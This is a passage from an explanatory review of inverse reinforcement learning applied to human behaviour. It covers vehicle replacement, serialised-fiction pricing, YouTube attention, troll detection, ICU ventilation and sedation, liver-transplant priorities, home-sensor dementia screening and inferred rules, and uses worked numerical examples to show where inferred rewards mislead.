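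If a worn engine costs $c$ more per month to run and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, the log odds of replacement satisfy

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}-\ln\frac{0.001}{0.999}=c+0.99\times0.98\times3.91.$$

The left side is 3.96, so $c$ is about 0.17. The same method gives a replacement cost of 6.98, or about 42 months of the extra running cost. A researcher who assumed that the manager ignored the future would drop the last term and get 3.96 for $c$ and 6.91 for replacement, which is less than two months of the extra running cost. If a replacement costs $7,000, the extra running cost is $167 a month under the first estimate and about $4,000 under the second. Both estimates fit the replacement record perfectly, but the garage's repair bills would show which is more accurate.

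Rust's method has the same kind of loop as maximum-entropy IRL. The formulas stay simple under the assumption that anything the manager knows but the researcher doesn't is unrelated from month to month. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that researchers make it largely to save computation. It would fail if an engine had a persistent fault that the manager could hear but that can't be detected from the mileage.

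Economists have since applied this approach to whole markets. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and others of how people in Denmark own and trade cars. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so there is little past data on how people would behave under a low tax. The researchers inferred people's preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used them to calculate the effects of other tax rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

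Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests, but a crash test uses a real car, while these simulate the public's response as well as the policy.

### Readers of serialised fiction

A reader of a serial faces a similar problem to the fleet manager, because they pay or wait for each chapter partly for the sake of what comes later. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that sells fiction in instalments. They used adversarial IRL with neural networks and included the text of the chapters in the state, so the inferred reward could depend on what a reader had just read.

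Readers pay to continue a series but not to leave it, so the reward depends on the action, and adversarial IRL needs a further assumption to identify it. Lee and colleagues normalised the reward by setting both the reward for leaving and the value of having left to zero. The value of being at a chapter is then minus the logarithm of the share of readers who leave there.

Suppose 20% of readers leave at chapter 5 and 5% leave at chapter 6, and everyone else reads on. The value of being at chapter 5 is then $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, and the value of being at chapter 6 is 3.00. With a discount factor of 0.9 per chapter, the immediate reward for reading chapter 5 is

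$$\ln 0.8+1.61-0.9\times3.00=-1.31.$$

Four out of five readers continue, but according to the model, chapter 5 alone is not worth its price to them, and they read it to reach chapter 6.

That interpretation depends on giving leaving a reward of zero. Suppose chapter 5 ends on a cliffhanger, so that leaving at chapter 6 feels bad and has a reward of −1. The value of being at chapter 6 is then only 2.00, and the reward for reading chapter 5 becomes −0.41. The readers' choices are the same either way, so we can't tell from the records how much of their persistence comes from disliking chapter 5 less and how much from looking forward to chapter 6. A reward of zero is also harder to defend if people who leave one series usually start another on the same platform.

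The method uses the chapters that actually followed instead of a formula for how readers predict the next chapter. This assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) instead represents those expectations directly, by having a language model write possible continuations of the story. Researchers can then distinguish how much readers enjoy an exciting chapter itself from how much it leads them to expect more excitement. A platform deciding whether to make chapters more exciting needs the combined effect, but finding out what readers enjoy requires separating the two.

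### Differences between readers

Lee and colleagues also allowed for readers with different preferences. Ignoring these differences can make a series seem to improve when it doesn't. Suppose half the readers have a 30% chance of leaving at every chapter and the other half a 5% chance. At the first chapter, 17.5% leave. By the tenth, most of the first group has gone and 6.5% of those remaining leave, so fitting one reward function to all readers would make the value of continuing appear to rise from 1.74 to 2.73.

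econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation of a software package that Rawat wrote, sets out how the method finds the groups:

1. Guess a reward function for each group, and work out the policy it implies.
2. For each reader, calculate the probability of belonging to each group from how well its policy predicts that reader's choices.
3. Fit each group's reward function again by adversarial IRL, weighting each reader's record by this probability.
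4. Return to step 2 until the results settle.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of readers, one that pays for 70% of the locked chapters it reaches and one that pays for 10%. A reader who pays for only one of her first three locked chapters has a 44% chance of belonging to the first group. If she pays for two of the three, the chance is 94%.

In the real data, Lee and colleagues found two main groups, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", which together account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. The names describe only what the readers do. Someone who waits may be patient or short of money, and a discount would affect these two kinds of reader differently.

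### The simulated prices

Lee and colleagues used the inferred rewards to simulate several changes to the platform's policies. Free access to some chapters could increase a reader's later purchases, longer delays could shift reading towards paid chapters, and prices that took account of the text could raise revenue while keeping overall reading about the same. They recommend charging for the most engaging chapters and leaving weaker ones free.

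The example shows how giving a chapter away could raise revenue. Suppose every chapter has the same price, which lowers the reward for reading by 1 unit. If the platform makes chapter 5 free, the share who read it rises from 80% to 91.6%. For every 100 readers who reach it, the platform loses 80 sales and gains about 12 readers who can go on to buy later chapters. If 5% of readers leave at each later chapter, these extra readers make up for the lost sales when at least nine paid chapters follow.

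Less of the inferred reward has to be correct to forecast the effect of a price change than the effect of a longer wait. A price change is like the driver's toll, so if the weight on money is right, a wrong reward for leaving doesn't affect the forecast. A longer wait is more like the closed road because it changes when the next chapter becomes available, so a wrong reward for leaving can make the forecast wrong.

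Delays may be harder to forecast even when the value for leaving is right. The econirl documentation reports a test on simulated readers with two known reward functions, in which the method put 89.5% of the readers in the correct group. The reward lost by acting on the estimates was at most 0.015 when the rewards shifted and 0.119 when the transition probabilities changed. The package gives no margins of error for the rewards that this method infers. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis of real readers because, according to econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, the data are proprietary.

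It is unclear whether anyone has tried the recommended prices. Lee and colleagues' abstract describes only simulated policies. Rawat and Rust say the study accurately predicted a treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment, but they give no details of the experiment, and their fuller account of the study covers only the simulations. The pricing results are best treated as untested forecasts.

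Without using IRL, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied real changes in waiting times in *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*. A fiction platform in the United States had shortened the wait for free chapters by different amounts, and they compared matched series before and after the change, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits led to considerably more reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic ones could replace sales with free reading. In some series, though, even deep cuts led loyal readers to buy more. Series with strong cliffhangers lost fewer sales.

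Another study, *The Cost of Free*, found that letting people choose between waiting and paying increased sales of serialised content, partly by attracting customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Both studies support the idea that free chapters can increase sales, but they do not test the inferred rewards, because many models that include some interest in later chapters would also predict this increase. A stronger test would fit the rewards to records from before the waits changed, then predict the size of the effect for each series.

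### Attention on YouTube

Someone browsing YouTube has to spend effort finding out whether a video is worth watching. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2020) includes this effort in its model of behaviour. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the person first chooses how closely to look, which determines how reliable their impression will be, and then acts on that impression. The person weighs the benefit of better decisions against the effort of paying attention. The researcher tries to infer both the person's reward and this effort from their choices.

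Suppose half of all videos are worth commenting on, and a viewer correctly decides whether to comment 80% of the time. If the effort she spends on attention is proportional to the information she gathers, as in Matejka and McKay's model, her odds of being right are $e^{g/\lambda}$, where $g$ is what she gains from choosing correctly and $\lambda$ is the effort required per unit of information. Her record gives only the ratio $g/\lambda$, which is $\ln 4$, so it doesn't show whether she cares a great deal and finds videos hard to judge, or cares little and finds them easy. If clearer titles halved $\lambda$, she would be right 94% of the time, and using a model that ignored attention would double the estimate of how much she cares.

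Researchers can test whether a person allocates attention sensibly by observing her in several settings. Suppose being right is worth 1 unit for short videos and 2 for long ones, and she is right on 80% of short videos and 70% of long ones. On average, she gains $0.8+2\times0.7=2.2$ from one video of each kind. If attention costs the same for both kinds, she could swap the two levels of attention and gain $0.7+2\times0.8=2.3$ at no extra cost, so no such cost can explain her behaviour.

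The test is weaker when the researcher doesn't know the gains, as is usual. He can then explain the same record by supposing that she cares more about short videos. If her comments pass the test, some combination of reward and the effort of paying attention fits them, but other combinations may fit as well. To predict the effect of clearer titles, a platform would need to separate reward from effort, for example by varying the titles at random.

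### Telling groups apart

Inferred rewards can be used to classify people even if the rewards don't match what those people want, as long as they differ reliably between groups. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) used them to detect Russian troll accounts on Twitter, which posed as ordinary users to influence public debate.

For example, suppose two users each value a reply at 2 units and the effort of writing a post at −0.5. One is well known and gets a reply to half her posts, while the other gets a reply to one in twenty. Under softmax choice, the well-known user posts on 62% of occasions and the other on 40%. A researcher who knows the value they put on effort but assumes that both get replies to a quarter of their posts infers that a reply is worth 4 units to the well-known user and 0.4 to the other. These estimates would help a classifier tell popular accounts from obscure ones, but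 they are wrong as measures of preference because both users value a reply equally.

There is also little reason to classify users by an inferred reward rather than by their behaviour. The researcher calculates the reward from the behaviour and an assumed environment, so the reward can't contain anything about the user that these don't. It may summarise a long record in a few useful numbers, but so may the frequencies of posts, replies and shares. To show that IRL helps, a study would have to compare it with a classifier that uses these frequencies. Even a good classifier may stop working if the people who run troll accounts change their habits.

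Financial trading also shows that it is possible to sort people without understanding them. In a standard model, an investor puts a share of her wealth equal to $\mu/(\gamma v)$ into a risky asset, where $\mu$ is the excess return she expects over a safe asset, $v$ is the variance of the return and $\gamma$ is her aversion to risk. If $v$ is 0.04, an investor who expects an excess return of 4% and has a risk aversion of 2 invests half her wealth, as does one who expects 8% and has a risk aversion of 4. A regulator who only wants to group accounts by strategy can safely put them together. But if both come to expect 6%, the first raises her share to 75% and the second cuts hers to 37.5%.

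Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and others, which separates beliefs from wants by assuming that a server wants only to win the game. It then infers his beliefs about his chances with each serve. The equivalent for a trader would be to assume a level of risk aversion and infer the returns the trader expects. That assumption is harder to justify because traders differ in how much risk they accept.

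Short records can also make people who are alike look different. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) applied maximum-entropy IRL to mobile data use, with a few weights, including one for sensitivity to price. An earlier model by Xu and others, based on nine months of data from a small number of users, had suggested large differences between customers. Suppose identical customers each make one choice a month and pick the cheaper plan 80% of the time. Over nine months, about 13% of them would pick it every time and about 9% would pick it five times or fewer. Estimating each customer's weights separately would make the first group look extremely sensitive to price and the second almost indifferent.

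The more recent *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies adversarial IRL to household electricity use. The state includes recent consumption and the average felt temperature over the past day, and the only action is a change in the amount of electricity used. The researchers avoid claiming that the inferred reward is a "direct psychological measure of household preferences", and describe it as a compact summary of behaviour. This limit is sensible, because a family in a badly insulated house will use more electricity in cold weather than a family with the same preferences in a better insulated one.

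### What the platform shows

A website's records show only what people chose from the options it offered them. Suppose a viewer likes thrillers and documentaries equally. Her home page always includes a thriller, but it includes a documentary on only 30% of visits. On each visit she picks one of the available films at random, so 85% of the films she watches are thrillers. A researcher who assumes that both were always available infers that she values a thriller 1.73 units more than a documentary.

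If the platform then ranks films by this inferred reward, the error grows. Suppose the platform halves the share of visits on which a documentary appears, to 15%. Thrillers now make up 92.5% of what she watches, and the inferred difference rises to 2.51. Her preferences haven't changed, but the new records seem to confirm the platform's estimate.

Recording what appeared on each page would solve the problem in this example, because she picks each of the two equally often when both are shown. This record would not be enough if the platform showed documentaries mainly on evenings when it predicted that she wanted one. She might then pick the documentary 80% of the time, and the researcher would infer a strong preference for documentaries in general. Showing some films at random would remove this bias, but some suggestions would be less relevant.

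Selection also affects studies like the one on serialised fiction. If the platform recommends each series to the people most likely to enjoy it, its records show how those readers respond to a paywall. Readers who arrive after a change to the recommendations could respond differently, even if the inferred rewards were right for the original audience.

### Watching more than intended

Even a complete record of what people saw and chose may not show what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with two ways of deciding, one impulsive and one deliberate. Time spent on a platform can rise while the user's benefit falls, because the impulsive system keeps her watching. In one version, the platform offers several items at each step. Offering more items makes it easier to find something worthwhile, but also makes it more likely that at least one will trigger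 the impulsive system. If each item has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the risk is 30% with one item and 83% with five.

*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) provides evidence that people consume more paid entertainment than they intend. Viewers of a drama series in the United States with very short episodes watched, on average, 23 more episodes than they had intended (82% more), which implies that they had planned to watch about 28 and watched about 51. They also spent $5.51 more than they had intended (23% more).

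A standard model would treat the extra viewing as a sign of enjoyment. Suppose viewers have the same chance of stopping after every episode, and the researcher sets the value of stopping to zero, as in the fiction study. The estimated value of continuing is then about $\ln 51$, or 3.9. If viewers had kept to their plans, the estimate would have been about $\ln 28$, or 3.3. The model would still accurately predict when people stop watching, so testing it on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem.

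Bao's model includes temptation, which Bao estimates lasts 6.6 minutes on average for each decision, so minute-long episodes trigger it repeatedly. Under this model, default time limits and compulsory breaks would make viewers better off. A model that treated every choice as a true preference would count the same measures as a loss, because they limit viewing that people appear to want.

The disagreement matters for pricing too. A platform that wants to forecast revenue can count every purchase, whether or not the customer regrets it. But if Lee and colleagues' policies led readers to buy more chapters, the extra sales would not by themselves show that readers were better off. Asking readers beforehand how much they planned to read and spend would give an independent measure, although those plans can also be wrong, since a reader may enjoy a story more than she expected.

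## Records of medical treatment and daily activity

Hospital records contain thousands of decisions by clinicians who generally want their patients to recover. But these decisions are harder to interpret than taxi trips, because researchers have to use the same records to estimate what a drug does and to infer why doctors gave it.

Researchers apply IRL to these records for three purposes. The first is to describe clinicians' aims, including how they weigh a tumour's size against the side effects of treatment. The description succeeds if it matches their real aims, even misguided ones. The second is to find decisions that most clinicians would not make, which requires only a good model of usual practice. The third is to supply a reward function for a program that recommends treatments. Its recommendations have to be good for the patient, and a reward function that described clinicians' aims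 perfectly would not guarantee that.

### Ventilators and sedatives

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They excluded patients who spent less than a day on a ventilator or were not successfully discharged, and analysed 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. They used 566 admissions for fitting and 141 for testing.

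The records were divided into ten-minute steps. At each step the ventilator could be on or off and propofol could be at one of four levels, which gives eight actions. The state consisted of 13 measurements, including heart rate, oxygen levels and age. The researchers based the reward's seven terms on a hospital's guidelines and used Bayesian IRL to infer the terms' weights, which add up to 1.

| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
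|---|---|
| Vital signs within a normal range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Being off it when oxygen measures are unsuitable (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. However, the best policy under the inferred reward weights matched doctors' actions in the test records 53.9% of the time, and the policy based on equal weights for all seven reward terms matched 53.5%. Three randomly chosen sets of weights did much worse, at 14% to 24%, so the records rule out some reward functions but do little to distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones.

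Most of the agreement on ventilation is also easy to achieve. Both policies matched more than 99% of ventilator settings, but the test records contain about 1,065 steps per admission. If doctors switched the ventilator on or off four times per stay, a rule that always repeated the previous setting would still be right 99.6% of the time.

The meaning of the largest weight, 0.28, is unclear. Yu and colleagues and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) both describe the term it applies to as a cost, but the printed formula adds that term to the reward. Unless this is a misprint, the weight means that doctors prefer to keep patients on the ventilator.

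### A sedative withheld at the bedside

None of the 13 measurements records how awake or agitated the patient is, although this is an obvious reason to change a sedative dose. The omission may help explain why the inferred policy matched only 54% of sedative doses. It can also make the inferred reward wrong, as an invented example shows.

A doctor has many patients with the same recorded measurements. She can see at the bedside that some are agitated and others are already drowsy, but nobody writes this down.

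| | Agitated patients | Drowsy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 40% | 60% |
| How often she gives the sedative | 90% | 5% |
| Stable next morning with the sedative | 60% | 10% |
| Stable next morning without it | 50% | 20% |

Overall, she gives the sedative to 39% of patients. A softmax model that cannot distinguish the two groups estimates that she prefers withholding it by 0.45 units, but for an agitated patient she prefers giving it by 2.2 units. A program that maximised the estimated reward would withhold the sedative from everyone with these measurements, including the agitated patients who need it.

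One proposed improvement is to describe doctors' goals by the outcomes they expect. In the method of Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a model first estimates what would happen to the patient under each possible treatment. The reward is then a weighted sum of these predicted outcomes. For a cancer patient with history $h$, it might be

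$$r(h,a) = w_U\,E[U \mid h,a] + w_Z\,E[Z \mid h,a],$$

where $U$ is the size of the tumour after treatment $a$ and $Z$ is the severity of side effects. Both weights should be negative. Bica and colleagues interpret a larger weight on the tumour as a sign that the doctor treats aggressively, although the comparison makes sense only if the two outcomes are on comparable scales. Measuring the tumour in different units would change its weight without changing any decision.

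Because the method uses the patient's whole history, it could partly solve the sedative problem. For example, a large dose an hour ago suggests the patient is drowsy now. But the method assumes no hidden confounders, which means that the record includes everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also assumes that every treatment has some chance of being chosen at every step.

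When a hidden confounder remains, the estimated effect of the drug is also wrong. In the example, giving the sedative to every patient would leave 30% stable the next morning, and giving it to none would leave 32% stable. But 56% of the patients who received it were stable, compared with 22% of those who did not, mainly because the doctor gave it to patients who were likely to do well anyway. A model that treated this difference as the drug's effect would infer that the doctor prefers her patients to be unstable, because she withholds an apparently effective drug from most of them.

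### What the remedies assume

Another option is to model part of the patient's condition as hidden, so that the doctor has to infer it. Chadi and Mousannif (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, report that Asoh and colleagues suggested this after inferring doctors' goals from diabetes records in 2013. This approach works best when the doctor relies on test results that are in the record. Researchers can then reconstruct what she believed about the patient from what she observed, as Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. They cannot do this if she based her decision on something she saw at the bedside that is not in the record.

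Researchers could also calculate how strong a hidden reason would have to be to overturn their conclusion. The doctor's overall odds of giving the sedative are 0.64. If a patient's drowsiness changed her odds by a factor of at most $k$, her odds for an agitated patient could be as high as $0.64k$. A factor of 1.6 could therefore be enough to turn an apparent dislike of the sedative into a preference for it, and in the example the factor is 171. This calculation shows how little the record supports a claim about her preference. Choosing a plausible limit for $k$ requires medical knowledge.

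A more direct check would be to give doctors written cases that contain all the information available to them, with the patient's alertness varied at random. This would provide evidence from outside the records, like a questionnaire in a laboratory study. The check assumes that doctors would make the same choices on paper as on a busy ward.

### Changing priorities for liver transplants

Medical practice changes, so one set of reward weights may not describe decisions recorded over many years. Hüyük and colleagues developed a method that lets the weights change over time, and applied it to American data on patients registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. Each decision was the choice of which patient on the waiting list received a newly available liver. The reward depended on eight features, including age, weight difference, blood-group mismatch and several blood tests.

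The researchers treated the decision about each liver as separate, with no effect on later ones. This removes the ambiguity about when a reward arrives, as the closed road did. They justified it by noting that earlier decisions barely affect which organs become available, but those decisions do affect who is still on the waiting list and how ill they are.

Two blood tests, creatinine and INR, were among the least important features in 2000. Their inferred importance rose after 2002, when doctors began to use a severity score called MELD that relies heavily on both. It fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions the score did not capture, and rose again from 2015, when a cap on these exceptions took effect. The method had no information about these events, so the match is useful evidence that it detected real changes in practice. The evidence is weaker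 for bilirubin, which is also part of the score but did not become more important until about 2008. The researchers suggested reasons for this delay only after seeing the result.

Hüyük and colleagues also tested the method on simulated decision makers who chose among real patients. When the simulated priorities changed suddenly, the more flexible version of the method had an average error of 0.150, compared with 0.262 for standard Bayesian IRL with fixed weights. Assuming that all features mattered equally gave an error of 0.238, which was better than Bayesian IRL. When priorities improved and then partly slipped back, the method's advantage over Bayesian IRL was small (0.140 against 0.154).

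The method treats changes in the weights as changes in what clinicians believe is important, but clinicians may have followed new guidance without changing their minds. The difference matters for predicting what doctors would do if the guidance disappeared, though not for checking whether the guidance affected practice, which is one use the researchers propose. Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim to identify anyone's "real intentions".

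### Separating goals from biased beliefs

Doctors can also misjudge the evidence they have. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework for inferring such biases along with goals. It divides a decision into two steps, in which a person turns observations into beliefs and then beliefs into actions. The researcher fixes some features of this process in advance, for example by assuming that the doctor knows how accurate a test is, and infers the rest from behaviour.

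In their main example, the decision maker maximises

$$E[\text{total reward}] - \alpha I_{\text{action}} - \beta I_{\text{model}} - \eta I_{\text{belief}}.$$

Each $I$ measures how far the doctor departs from a default, the first in her actions, the second in her assumptions about how the environment works, and the third in how she updates her beliefs. A doctor with a high $\alpha$ mostly follows habit, while one with a high $\eta$ seldom changes her beliefs much in response to new results. If the default is to choose every action equally often, the $\alpha$ term is equivalent to the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL.

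A diagnostic decision illustrates what the framework can and can't distinguish. Suppose 10% of patients at a clinic have dementia, and a memory test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the other patients. A patient then has a 31% chance of dementia after a positive result and a 3% chance after a negative one. Suppose also that a doctor orders a brain scan for 50% of patients who test positive and 29% of those who test negative.

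If the clinician's beliefs are correct and she chooses by a softmax rule, her behaviour implies a penalty of 1 unit for a scan and a value of 3.25 for finding a case. But she may be ignoring how rare dementia is and treating the chances as 80% and 20%. In that case, the same behaviour implies a penalty of 1.22 and a value of 1.52. Teaching her about the base rate would help only if she was ignoring it.

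If the researcher knows that a scan costs the doctor 1 unit, she can tell the explanations apart. A doctor who ignored the base rate, and still scanned half of the patients with positive results, would then scan 32% of those with negative results instead of 29%. Without that knowledge, both explanations fit perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on what the researcher chooses to hold fixed. Their framework makes these assumptions explicit, but it does not remove the need for them, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

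### Usual practice and good practice

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used IRL to look for poor decisions in the treatment of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from a later version of the MIMIC database. For each condition, they sorted patients' measurements into 200 groups, which they used as the states, and took four or five treatment options as the actions.

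Their method has three steps:

1. Apply maximum-entropy IRL to all the records to infer a reward for each state.
2. Compare each treatment with the one that leads to the highest expected reward in the next state, and average the shortfall over the patient's stay.
3. Remove the half of patients with the largest shortfalls, then apply IRL again to the rest.

The comparison covers only the next state, so a treatment that makes a patient worse for an hour and better the next day can count as a mistake. Removing records this way also makes the remaining decisions more uniform, whether or not they were better. In the sedative example, the model's preferred action is to withhold the drug. Removing the worst half of the records would therefore remove every patient who received the drug, although most of them were agitated and the doctor had treated them sensibly.

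The method measures departure from usual practice, which can differ from good practice even when the record is complete. Suppose four out of five doctors give drug A and the fifth gives drug B, which saves more lives. IRL assigns A a higher reward than B, by $\ln 4$ (about 1.39), and the method then marks the patients who received B as having received poor care.

As a partial check, Bovenzi and colleagues tested whether patients whose records were removed were more or less likely to die in hospital, and found no association for either condition ($p = 0.29$ for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Because death is only one outcome, they suggest looking at length of stay or the return of normal vital signs. Patients with larger shortfalls tended to end their stay in states with lower inferred rewards, but this isn't independent evidence because the same reward function ranked their treatment.

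Some of the inferred rewards are also hard to interpret as goals. In the 25 highest-valued sepsis states after the second fit, patients were breathing pure oxygen, which normally means they are very ill. The lowest-valued states averaged 94% oxygen, so the pattern may come from how the researchers selected or filled in measurements rather than from anything doctors wanted.

Bovenzi and colleagues also report that, for low blood pressure, following the usual practice would have increased the inferred reward slightly more for Black patients than for white patients, by 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1. (The introduction reports this difference for sepsis, but the results show it only for low blood pressure.) They see this difference as a sign of unequal care. It is reasonable to investigate further, but to show that Black patients received worse care, they would need evidence that the usual treatment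 would have improved those patients' health.

### Testing recommendations on patients

A program that recommends treatments needs stronger evidence than one that only describes what doctors do, because its errors can harm people. None of the clinical studies described here tested such a program in the care of new patients. Chadi and Mousannif's survey of work on diabetes, sepsis, ventilation and surgical skill doesn't report any such test either.

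Yu and colleagues conclude that their approach is better than the alternatives at keeping vital signs stable and avoiding a return to the ventilator, but the results they report measure how often its recommendations matched doctors' actions. A program that matched every action would do no better than the doctors, and where it disagrees with them, the match rate doesn't show who was right.

Researchers can try to estimate from old records how patients would have fared under a new policy, but few patients will have received exactly the treatment it recommends. If a policy agrees with doctors on 53.9% of steps and the agreements are independent, only about one patient in 480 would have followed it for ten steps in a row, less than two hours of care. Agreements in real records tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher, but estimates for a stay of several days could still depend on a handful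 of patients. The estimates would also be biased if doctors chose treatments for reasons that weren't recorded.

The data also come from few places. The review *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, two of which used IRL. All six used patients from American hospitals, and five used versions of MIMIC. A reward function inferred from MIMIC may partly reflect one hospital's habits and equipment.

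Chadi and Mousannif suggest that using IRL only to show clinicians which factors seem to drive their decisions may be safer than training a program on the inferred reward. The first approach avoids handing decisions to a program that nobody can interpret, but clinicians could still be misled if they treated a weight produced by missing information as advice.

### Movement around the home

Researchers have also used IRL outside hospitals to look for signs of illness in everyday behaviour. Lin and Cook (2020), in *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight older people whose homes had motion sensors. Four were cognitively healthy and four had cognitive decline, including one with early dementia. The recordings lasted between 149 and 1,788 days.

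The researchers divided each floor plan into a grid. The state was the resident's position and the time, and the actions were to stay put or move to one of the eight neighbouring squares. When the sensors missed part of a path, the researchers filled in the missing squares. They treated each day as one trajectory and inferred weights for 14 features, ten for the time spent in particular places and four for the amount of movement there.

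Residents with cognitive decline had higher weights for time in the bedroom, while healthy residents had higher weights for time in the living room and kitchen. A classifier using these weights predicted a resident's group with 84% accuracy. This can't be the share of the eight homes classified correctly, because six would be 75% and seven would be 87.5%. Lin and Cook's data contain 208 monthly samples, 148 of them from healthy residents. If the classifier was tested on these samples, always answering "healthy" would have been right 71% of the time. The classifier could also have learned to recognise individual homes, since its training data would have included other months from the same home. Training on seven homes and testing on the eighth, for each home in turn, would prevent this.

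Lin and Cook also compared each resident's weights at the beginning and end of the recordings. The average p-value was 0.40 for residents with cognitive decline and 0.43 for healthy residents. They interpreted these figures as the probability that behaviour had stayed the same, but a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. It also depends on the amount of data, which varied widely between homes. By the same measure, the two groups differed from each other about as much as the healthy residents differed among themselves, with an average p-value of 0.32 in both cases.

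The features that best separated the groups were the amount of movement near the toilet and the time spent there. Lin and Cook note that some residents with cognitive decline had other health and mobility problems, which could explain both. A resident with poor mobility may need twenty minutes to get to the bathroom and back, but the model can represent the delay only as a preference for being there. This may not matter for a screening tool if the pattern holds in new homes. As with the troll accounts, though, the recorded behaviour might work just as well as the inferred preferences.

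## Rules, norms and behaviour towards others

A person who never enters a particular room may dislike it, or someone may have told her to keep out. A reward function represents both as dislike. Entering lowers her reward, so she will still go in if she gains enough by it. A rule, or constraint, instead removes entering from her options, however much she would gain.

### A rule and a large penalty

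Suppose the commuter could save five minutes by driving down a street closed to through traffic. At her usual 0.277 units per minute, the saving is worth 1.39 units, yet in 200 mornings she never takes that street. She may be following a rule, or she may attach a penalty of 10 units to using it. Under softmax choice with that penalty, she would use the street on about 0.02% of mornings, so there is a 96% chance that she would never use it in 200 mornings.

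The two explanations give different forecasts if roadworks lengthen her legal route.

| Minutes saved by the banned street | Value of the saving | Share using it, penalty of 10 | Share using it, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.02% | 0% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| 36 | 10.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 45 | 12.5 | 92% | 0% |

Her record of 200 mornings without a violation rules out only penalties below about 5.6 units, which equals 20 minutes of travel. Any larger penalty would produce such a record at least 5% of the time.

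*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example without noise. A shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 9, but people always take the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortcut explains this as well as a ban does. If the detour's reward falls to 8, people who face the penalty switch to the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 to them, while those who face the ban keep taking the detour.

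Researchers call a rule that allows a limited number of violations a soft constraint. Suppose a commuter lets herself use a banned street on at most 1% of mornings. She behaves as if the penalty for using it were 6.0 units on ordinary mornings, when it saves five minutes, and 17.1 units during roadworks, when it saves 45 minutes. A soft constraint therefore acts like a penalty that grows with the benefit of breaking the rule, and a researcher who estimated the penalty on ordinary mornings would predict too many violations during the roadworks.

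### Inferring rules from behaviour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers rules from a record of people who obey them. It usually assumes that the researcher already knows the reward, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy that obeys the rules inferred so far. At first there are none.
2. Compare this policy with the record. If the policy goes somewhere that people never go, add a rule against going there.
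3. Return to step 1 until the policy behaves like the people in the record.

Without some restraint, this procedure could ban everything that people happened not to do. Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method, which Liu and colleagues describe, therefore adds a rule only if it makes the observed behaviour much more probable. Suppose three paths across a park have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a walker takes the path worth 2 on all ten visits. With no rules, the probability of these choices under a softmax model is about one in 700,000. Banning the path worth 3 raises the probability to 28%. Banning the path worth 0 as well would raise it to 100%, but 28% is high enough that there is little reason to add a second rule.

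The inferred ban depends on the assumed rewards being right. If the path worth 3 is muddy and the researcher doesn't know this, the method wrongly infers a rule from people's dislike of mud. Some methods infer rewards and rules together, but Liu and colleagues warn that many combinations explain the same behaviour. Even when the rewards are known, different sets of rules can fit equally well, because banning a place that nobody wanted to visit doesn't change what people do.

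Records of people with different goals can help distinguish rules from dislikes, since such people are less likely to share a dislike than a rule. Lindner and colleagues used such records in 2024 in a method that does not require knowing the rewards. The method allows only mixtures of the behaviour already observed, so it also forbids harmless actions that nobody happened to try. People with different goals may also all avoid a place because it is dangerous, even if no social rule forbids going there.

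Researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated grids and robots, where they set the rules themselves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also uses a quadcopter and a swimming robot. In Liu and colleagues' survey, the main test bed with human data uses recordings of traffic on German motorways, with a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres as its rules. A driver who only just met both limits would be half a second behind the car in front, so these limits describe careful driving poorly. Liu and colleagues note that the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather, and that researchers have done little to show that inferred rules carry over to real settings.

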